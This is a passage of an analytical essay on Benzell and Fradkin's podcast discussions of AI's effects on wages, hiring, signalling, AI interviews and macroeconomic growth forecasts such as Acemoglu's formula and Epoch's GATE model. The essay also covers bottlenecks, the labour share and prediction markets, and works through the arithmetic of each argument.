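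According to Benzell and Fradkin's show notes, Fradkin disagreed because he distrusts short studies and because past technologies have tended to favour highly skilled workers. The first reason is good, because a study of a few months measures how much people produce in their current jobs. It can't show how many novices the firm will hire next year, or what it will pay once everyone has the assistant. The second is weaker because it assumes AI will resemble earlier technologies. But 55% is close to even odds, so Fradkin was mainly declining to share Benzell's optimism.

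The model they read, by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamas, helps explain why the two might disagree. In the model, a firm faces a constant stream of problems. A worker tries each one first and passes it up to a "solver" if it is too hard. People differ in how much they know, and AI can fill either position. The effect on wages depends on which position it fills.

For example, suppose an expert can handle 100 hard problems a month, and the workers below solve 60% of the problems they see and pass the other 40% up. The expert can then support a team that handles 250 problems a month. If AI that solves 80% replaces the workers, only 20% go up, so the same expert can support 500. The expert's time becomes more valuable, but the workers lose their jobs. If AI instead takes the expert's role, the workers keep their jobs and can get help with the 40% they would have failed to solve. The least knowledgeable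 workers then have the most to gain.

The assistant in the call-centre study was closer to a solver, because it helped people who were still doing the work. An AI agent that does the work is closer to the worker in the model. We therefore can't assume that the study's result for novices applies to agents, and this is a better argument for Fradkin's position than the study's length. Fradkin wanted an AI worker to take over tedious jobs such as coding and receipts, but he thought AI that acts as an expert or manager might bring the economy more growth and less inequality.

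The hosts' main objection was to the model's use of the word "manager" for the person who handles the difficult cases, whom they would call an expert. Managers also set a direction, build a team, and hire and fire people, none of which is in the model. The objection matters for wages because AI could become an excellent expert long before it could run a department. The hosts were also unsure how to classify Uber drivers. A driver might count as a worker with an AI manager, since an algorithm already directs the driver from minute to minute, or as a small business owner who will soon have AI agents to do the paperwork.

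Benzell moved slightly towards Fradkin's view after reading the paper. The notes give no new figure for Fradkin.

### When everyone can write a good application

AI could also reduce the hiring of young people, even if it does none of their work, by making it harder for employers to tell which of them are good. Employers can check an experienced applicant's record, but a new graduate often has little more to show than a CV and a cover letter.

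Bo Cowgill explained the problem on the podcast using the theory of signalling, which the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s. A signal separates strong candidates from weak ones only if it is harder for weak candidates to send. If a well-informed letter takes a strong candidate one hour and a weak one ten, and a chance of the job is worth five hours' effort, only strong candidates will write one. The letter is then informative even if the job itself involves no letter writing. If AI cuts the time to ten minutes for everyone, all the candidates will send a good letter and the employer will learn nothing from it.

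Other outcomes are possible. The paper by Cowgill and two co-authors combines a model with an experiment, and Benzell and Fradkin, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, summarise its answer as "it depends". In some conditions AI makes candidates look more alike and confuses recruiters. In others it makes skill easier to see, because the best people can do things with AI that weaker candidates can't. The result depends on whether AI substitutes for a candidate's knowledge or makes that knowledge more useful.

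Benzell pointed out that schools were helping pupils with their CVs long before language models. Cowgill agreed that the problem is older than AI and compared it to tutoring for university entrance tests. So AI may be speeding up an existing decline in the value of applications, which makes AI's effect hard to isolate.

Cowgill expected employers to rely more on referrals, since a recommendation from someone they know is still hard to fake. The conversation also covered charging people to apply. Fradkin thought that LinkedIn's paid tier, which gives users a limited number of ways to show special interest in a job, was only the beginning of such schemes. The reasoning is sound, because applicants with a limited number of signals have to choose which jobs to use them on. But fees favour applicants with more money, whether or not they are good, and referrals favour people who already know someone,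 so neither would do much for a new graduate without connections.

### Interviews run by AI

Employers can use AI too. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real call-centre jobs in the Philippines to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters then read or listened to the interviews and decided whom to hire.

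According to Benzell and Fradkin, applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by humans, 18% more likely to start a job, and 18% more likely to stay at least four months. That is only around four more lasting hires per thousand applicants, because with human interviewers about 10% of applicants got an offer, 6% accepted, and 2% were still in the job after 120 days. The AI found more workers who were acceptable, but there is no sign that they were better workers, since starts and four-month stays rose by the same proportion. People who started after an AI interview were about as likely to stay as those who started after a human one.

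Fradkin read the results similarly. He called the experiment "absurdly impressive" and thought the two methods mostly picked the same people, with a few borderline candidates added. The AI covered more topics and kept closer to the planned questions, which he expected to make hiring decisions less noisy.

His main objection was that applicants could talk to the AI immediately but had to wait for an appointment with a human. Someone who has just applied may be keener and better prepared than the same person a week later. Part of the benefit could therefore come from speed, and a firm might get some of it by hiring more human interviewers. The same convenience may explain why most applicants who had a choice picked the AI. Fradkin also noted that the AI hadn't automated the hiring decision, and that applicants might learn to game the interview once they knew how it worked, which wouldn't show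 up in an experiment that took them by surprise.

Fradkin's move from 20% to 75% on call centres mixes two different questions. He first gave a 20% chance that AI would be better than a human "solely based on match quality", meaning how well the people hired suited the job, and later a 75% chance that AI interviews would be worth the money if a firm used them properly. Before giving the 20%, he had said that a worse interview could still pay for itself because recruiting is so expensive. His starting figure for value for money would probably have been well above 20%, so the twelvefold change in odds overstates how much the study changed his mind.

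He barely changed his view about other jobs, and that caution is easier to defend. Call-centre work is fairly uniform, and the recruiter wanted many people for it. An interviewer that approves more candidates doesn't help a university with one post to fill, and the candidates also use the interview to decide whether they want to work there.

On the broader question of whether AI will significantly improve how people are matched to jobs within five to ten years, Fradkin stayed at 55% and Benzell went from 75% to 76%. Fradkin was puzzled that Benzell had moved even that much, because he himself had never doubted that the technology would work by then. He was unsure how everyone would respond to it. AI interviews save the employer's time but not the applicant's, so if employers react by interviewing far more people, applicants could spend longer looking for work than they do now.

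## Can studies of tasks and firms predict growth in the whole economy?

Estimates of AI's aggregate effect differ widely, even among people who start from similar evidence about tasks. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined, by at most 0.66% over ten years. In Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025), world output grows by 23% in 2027 alone under the default settings. Fradkin's expectations are between the two and much closer to Acemoglu's.

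### Acemoglu's formula

Acemoglu's estimate comes from one multiplication:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

This is a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. If an activity makes up 5% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.5% more productive. Acemoglu put the share of tasks at 4.6% and the cost saving at 14.4%, which multiply to about 0.66%. His estimate for GDP, which adds the effect of extra investment, is about 1%.

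Both inputs rest on studies of tasks and firms. For the share, Acemoglu used ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, which imply that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. He kept only 23% of those because a study of computer vision found that automation would pay for itself in about that fraction of cases. For the saving, he averaged a 40% gain in a writing experiment and a 14% gain in the call-centre study to get 27%. This saving applies only to labour, which makes up a little over half of costs, so the total saving is about 14.4%.

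The two inputs don't match very well. Daniel Rock, a co-author of *GPTs are GPTs*, explained in Benzell and Fradkin's *What can we learn from AI exposure* that Acemoglu had used the paper's experimental automation ratings, which Rock doesn't much like. Those ratings ask whether a model could do a task with nobody involved, but the savings come from people who used AI as an assistant. Rock put the share of tasks that AI could speed up with the right software around it at about 46%. With that share, the same 14.4% saving gives 6.6% over ten years, which is ten times Acemoglu's figure. It is also close to the 0.7 percentage points a year that Rock said the OECD had calculated from the exposure scores with its own model.

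The formula also leaves out some possible productivity gains. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four ways Acemoglu thinks AI could raise productivity, and the 0.66% covers only the cost savings on existing tasks. It excludes entirely new tasks for people, which are central to the "pro-worker AI" that Acemoglu discussed with Fradkin and Benzell on the podcast in September 2026. It also excludes new science. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution post named after the paper, raises the question of where that exclusion stops, and whether better software engineering would count as new science.

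I think Acemoglu's arithmetic is fine for small changes, but his result depends almost entirely on the 4.6% figure. He chose a reasonable estimate for the AI of 2023, but the best models then were far weaker than those that now match professionals on most of GDPval's tasks, so it is a poor upper limit for the decade.

### GATE and the 23% forecast

Epoch AI's model has three linked parts. First, investment in chips and research raises "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better hardware and software. Second, effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do. That share follows an S-shaped curve that by default reaches full automation, including all physical work, at about 10^36 training operations. GPT-4 took about 10^25. Third, in a fairly standard growth model, AI workers add to output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips, which raises effective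 compute again.

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the podcast episode on GATE, Benzell suggested odds of one in a thousand for 23% growth, and Fradkin answered "somewhere in that range" because so much of GDP is hard to expand quickly. He mentioned the housing stock, medical research that still needs clinical trials, and patients who may not accept a robot surgeon straight away. As an illustration, if slow sectors make up 60% of the economy and grow by 3%, the other 40% would have to grow by 53% in a single year for total growth to reach 23%.

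Fradkin thought the second part of the model was the weakest, because nobody knows the shape of the curve. During the episode he changed one setting, the range of compute over which automation happens, from 55% to 40%, and the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He found this suspicious, since "no one has a clue about this parameter". Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the website would accept and still got 10% growth in 2030, so the model isn't much use for judging how likely fast growth is.

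Another problem was that GATE treats all physical capital apart from computers as the same, but full automation would need robots that nobody has built yet. Fradkin compared this with electric cars, which still haven't replaced the existing fleet.

Fradkin thought GATE wasn't optimistic enough in one respect. In the model, AI takes over tasks but never invents anything or makes existing machines work better. His example of what this leaves out was a warehouse that uses AI to decide when to turn the heating on and off. Acemoglu's formula has much the same omission, so the two estimates that differ most both leave out improvements in technology.

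Reading the paper hardly changed Fradkin's odds; he described the update as "a tiny bit on a tiny bit". Benzell did a rough check in the style of Acemoglu's formula. If about a quarter of work can be done remotely and AI can't do the rest for now, a 20% overall gain would require that entire quarter to improve by about 80% almost at once.

Fradkin still valued GATE for connecting technologists and economists, because it states the technologists' assumptions clearly enough to argue about. That seems right to me. One of those assumptions has since become easier to test.

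### From code to finished software

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, the supply of each input limits how much can be gained by adding more of the other. GATE assumes the same elasticity for every pair of tasks in the economy, which Benzell thought was absurd for tasks like trimming a hedge and pouring a latte. Fradkin said that macroeconomists make this kind of assumption all the time, but that it was very important to get it right here.

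In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated the elasticity for one industry. They combined the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their use of AI. They then compared developers who started using a tool with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity, measured in saved changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

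The gains shrink as code gets closer to becoming a product. The number of projects rose by 50%, but the number of releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort.

To see how restrictive 0.25 is, suppose output depends on AI (A) and human effort (H) with equal weights, and that both start at 1. At an elasticity of 0.25 the standard formula is

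output = (0.5 × A^−3 + 0.5 × H^−3)^(−1/3).

Doubling the AI input raises output by about 21%. Doubling it again brings the total gain to only about 25%, and unlimited AI would bring it to about 26%. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling AI would raise output by 33%, and unlimited AI would double it. In the first case, the economy could grow by 23% in one year if its AI input rose about 2.4-fold, but after that more AI could add hardly anything unless people also did more or the work itself changed.

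The equal weights are my assumption, and the 0.25 applies to a workflow that people designed before AI. If agents learn to review and test code, they take over some of the human steps and the ceiling rises. Fradkin made this argument about production in general when he discussed GATE. He expects the largest gains once AI can do every complementary step of a process, because a firm can then expand the process without waiting for people. This could happen in one industry long before it happens in the whole economy.

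The fall from 180% to 30% is also a little misleading. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan article, that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. The fairer comparison is therefore probably between 140% and 30%, which is still a large drop. Developers may also adopt a new tool just as a project gets busy, and matching them to similar developers can't fully rule this out.

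Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no more total usage. Bottlenecks are only one possible reason. People have limited time for apps, so a better app may take users from a worse one, leaving total usage flat even though users are happier. Or the new apps may be ones that hardly anyone wanted. Fradkin gave the example of his podcast's transcripts, which AI has largely automated. Without AI, the hosts probably wouldn't have had transcripts at all.

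The coding study, which Fradkin and Benzell discussed on the podcast in July 2026, follows a gain from the task to the product. Acemoglu's formula and GATE both lack this kind of evidence. If software work makes up 2% of an economy, a 30% gain in the product adds about 0.6% to output. An economist who measured only the 180% gain in coding would estimate 3.6%, which is six times as much.

### Bottlenecks inside jobs and firms

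Bottlenecks can benefit the people who work in them. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, has applied the O-ring theory of production, in which tasks multiply each other's value, to single jobs. In Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, he argued that automating one task can make a worker's remaining tasks more valuable, and that workers will shift their attention to those tasks.

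Suppose a job has two tasks, each done at 80% of the best possible quality, and the quality of the result is the product of the two, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If AI does the first task perfectly, the result rises to 0.80, and if the worker then uses the freed time to improve the second task to 90%, it rises to 0.90. A study that measured only the automated task would miss the gain from the second, so studies of tasks can underestimate gains as well as exaggerate them. Benzell doubted that workers in most jobs can shift their effort so freely.

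Kevin Bryan, also at Toronto, told the hosts of Justified Posteriors in June 2026 that the main obstacle is how organisations work. Bryan described four stages in the adoption of any technology. First, individuals do their existing tasks faster. Next, a whole organisation does an existing task with the new tool. Then the organisation takes on tasks that the technology has made worthwhile. The last stage is new tasks that also require suppliers or regulators to change, as with driverless taxis. Bryan knew of no large established organisation that had reached the third stage for anything important.

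Most experiments on AI and work measure the first stage. Even accurate measurements of it may be little help in predicting how long the other three stages will take.

Fradkin objected that new technologies spread faster than they used to. Smartphones spread extremely quickly, and by some measures AI has spread even faster. Bryan answered that this speed applies to the first stage, when a person can start using a tool without anyone's agreement. I find Bryan more convincing here, but another of Fradkin's arguments avoids the problem. He expects much of the growth to come from new companies that build their production around AI from the start, so they have no old routines to change.

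Firms may also be investing in ways that the statistics miss. If a company moves 5 of its 100 workers from making products to redesigning how everyone works, measured output falls at first. When the redesign succeeds, output rises without any visible new investment. Rock and two co-authors call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Fradkin thinks it is probably already happening with AI, and that the gains might appear in GDP five or ten years later.

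Fradkin is less sure that anyone can measure the hidden investment. Rock estimates it from share prices. If a dollar of research spending adds $1.10 to a company's market value, Rock treats the extra ten cents as an unmeasured asset. Fradkin replied that companies also become valuable because they have market power, and called the statistical problems with such estimates "fatal". Rock answered that the ability to earn high profits is an asset too. That is true for shareholders, but a company that raises its prices hasn't made the economy more productive, so I think Fradkin's objection stands. The objection also makes the J-curve hard to test for now, because weak productivity figures are consistent with hidden investment whether or not it eventually raises output.

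### The labour share in a hundred years

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, looked much further ahead in *We Won't Be Missed*, which Fradkin heard him present at a conference on transformative AI. Restrepo assumes that computing power, including robots, grows without limit and can eventually do all valuable work. He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing, and machines end up doing all of it. Some accessory work, such as live music, may stay with people because the machines are more useful elsewhere. The economy then grows with its computing power while human work adds a roughly fixed amount, so the labour share, the part of income paid to workers, approaches zero.

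Fradkin disliked the word "bottleneck" here because most people at the conference took it to mean a small step that still needs a person, such as giving an AI a bank account number.

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin considered what the labour share would be a hundred years after the arrival of AI that can do any job. Fradkin thought a share below 1% was "pretty unlikely". The paper didn't change his mind, and he had difficulty with it because a result about infinity doesn't establish when anything happens.

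Some arithmetic supports him. Workers now get about 60% of income. If total wages never rose again and the economy grew by 3% a year, their share would still be about 3% after a century. At 5% a year, it would be below half a percent. The same theorem fits both cases, but how quickly the share falls depends on the growth rate.

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If the economy grew twentyfold and total wages doubled, the labour share would fall from 60% to 6%. Fradkin is described in the show notes as agnostic on whether average real wages will be higher after a hundred years, but in the conversation he put the chance at about 80%, while Benzell put it at 70%.

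Restrepo argued that wages can't fall because, in the model, people could always leave the AI economy and recreate the old one among themselves. Fradkin didn't base his optimism on this, which he called "a ridiculous argument", and he worried that machines might use up the resources people would need. He also pointed out that people who own some of the machines can live well without wages, so who owns the machines may matter more than the labour share.

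### Is GDP the right thing to predict?

GDP may be a poor guide to what people gain from AI. It counts goods and services mostly at their prices, so a free app that becomes much more useful may add nothing to GDP. Statisticians try to adjust for quality, but this is hard to do for digital services. In the GATE episode, Benzell said he could imagine economists a century from now finding large improvements in people's lives that today's figures left out.

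Fradkin and Benzell devoted an episode in August 2026 to a paper by Trammell and Jones on measuring living standards. Measurement affects how we judge every forecast in this debate, because a forecaster could be right about living standards and wrong about GDP. But we can't defend GATE's 23% forecast by blaming bad measurement, because GATE forecasts ordinary output and doesn't include improvements in quality. Fradkin still has a practical reason to watch GDP, because large political arguments depend on its measured growth rate.

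### Forecasts, and a proposal to pay for better ones

In June 2026, Bryan recalled visiting an AI lab a couple of years earlier with Fradkin and a few other economists. When the lab's computer scientists asked how much AI would add to productivity in the short run, the economists said perhaps 1% a year through 2030, or somewhat less. Bryan said the figures for 2024 to 2026 had proved them right. Those figures are some evidence against a very fast takeoff, but they can't show how much of the change in productivity came from AI.

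Bryan also works on surveys that ask economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters about AI's effects. In the middle scenario, respondents expect roughly one extra percentage point of growth a year. Over ten years this adds up to about 10%, roughly sixteen times Acemoglu's 0.66%. Bryan puts Acemoglu at about the 1st percentile of the sample and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at about the 99th.

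Bryan cares most about whether AI will speed up science, which Acemoglu's estimate leaves out. In June he said that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would be an example of a major advance by AI working alone. OpenAI's agents produced a solution three months later. He had also said that such results don't by themselves imply a takeoff, because someone still has to build the laboratories, run the trials and get the approvals.

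Fradkin takes part in these surveys but doubts their value. He told Bryan that he didn't think economists were very good at forecasting, and that people keen on AI may be more likely to answer the surveys. Bryan replied that governments and companies will act on some forecast anyway, and that a bad one could lead to taxes or bans on the wrong things.

Fradkin has since proposed getting better forecasts by subsidising markets in which people bet on specific outcomes. He and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, ask for the money in *Well capitalized prediction markets for measuring AI's economic impacts*. A post in the podcast's newsletter, *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, makes the same case and suggests that AI labs, large technology companies and philanthropic donors should pay. The markets would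 cover events that people can learn about in advance and that matter for decisions such as a college graduate's choice of career.

The money matters because good forecasts take work. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and after a week of research a trader thinks the true probability is 30%. The trader's expected profit is 10 cents per contract. If only a thousand contracts are available at that price, the trader can expect to make $100 for the week's work. If a subsidy lets the trader buy a million, the expected profit is $100,000, and far more people will do the research.

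Fradkin and Karger acknowledge that the project could fail if they can't raise enough money or if regulators make such markets illegal. Another difficulty, I think, is that a market can settle a bet on productivity growth in 2030 but not on how much of that growth AI caused, because nobody will observe 2030 without AI. Graduates could therefore use the markets to see which jobs are likely to shrink, but economists could still disagree about why.
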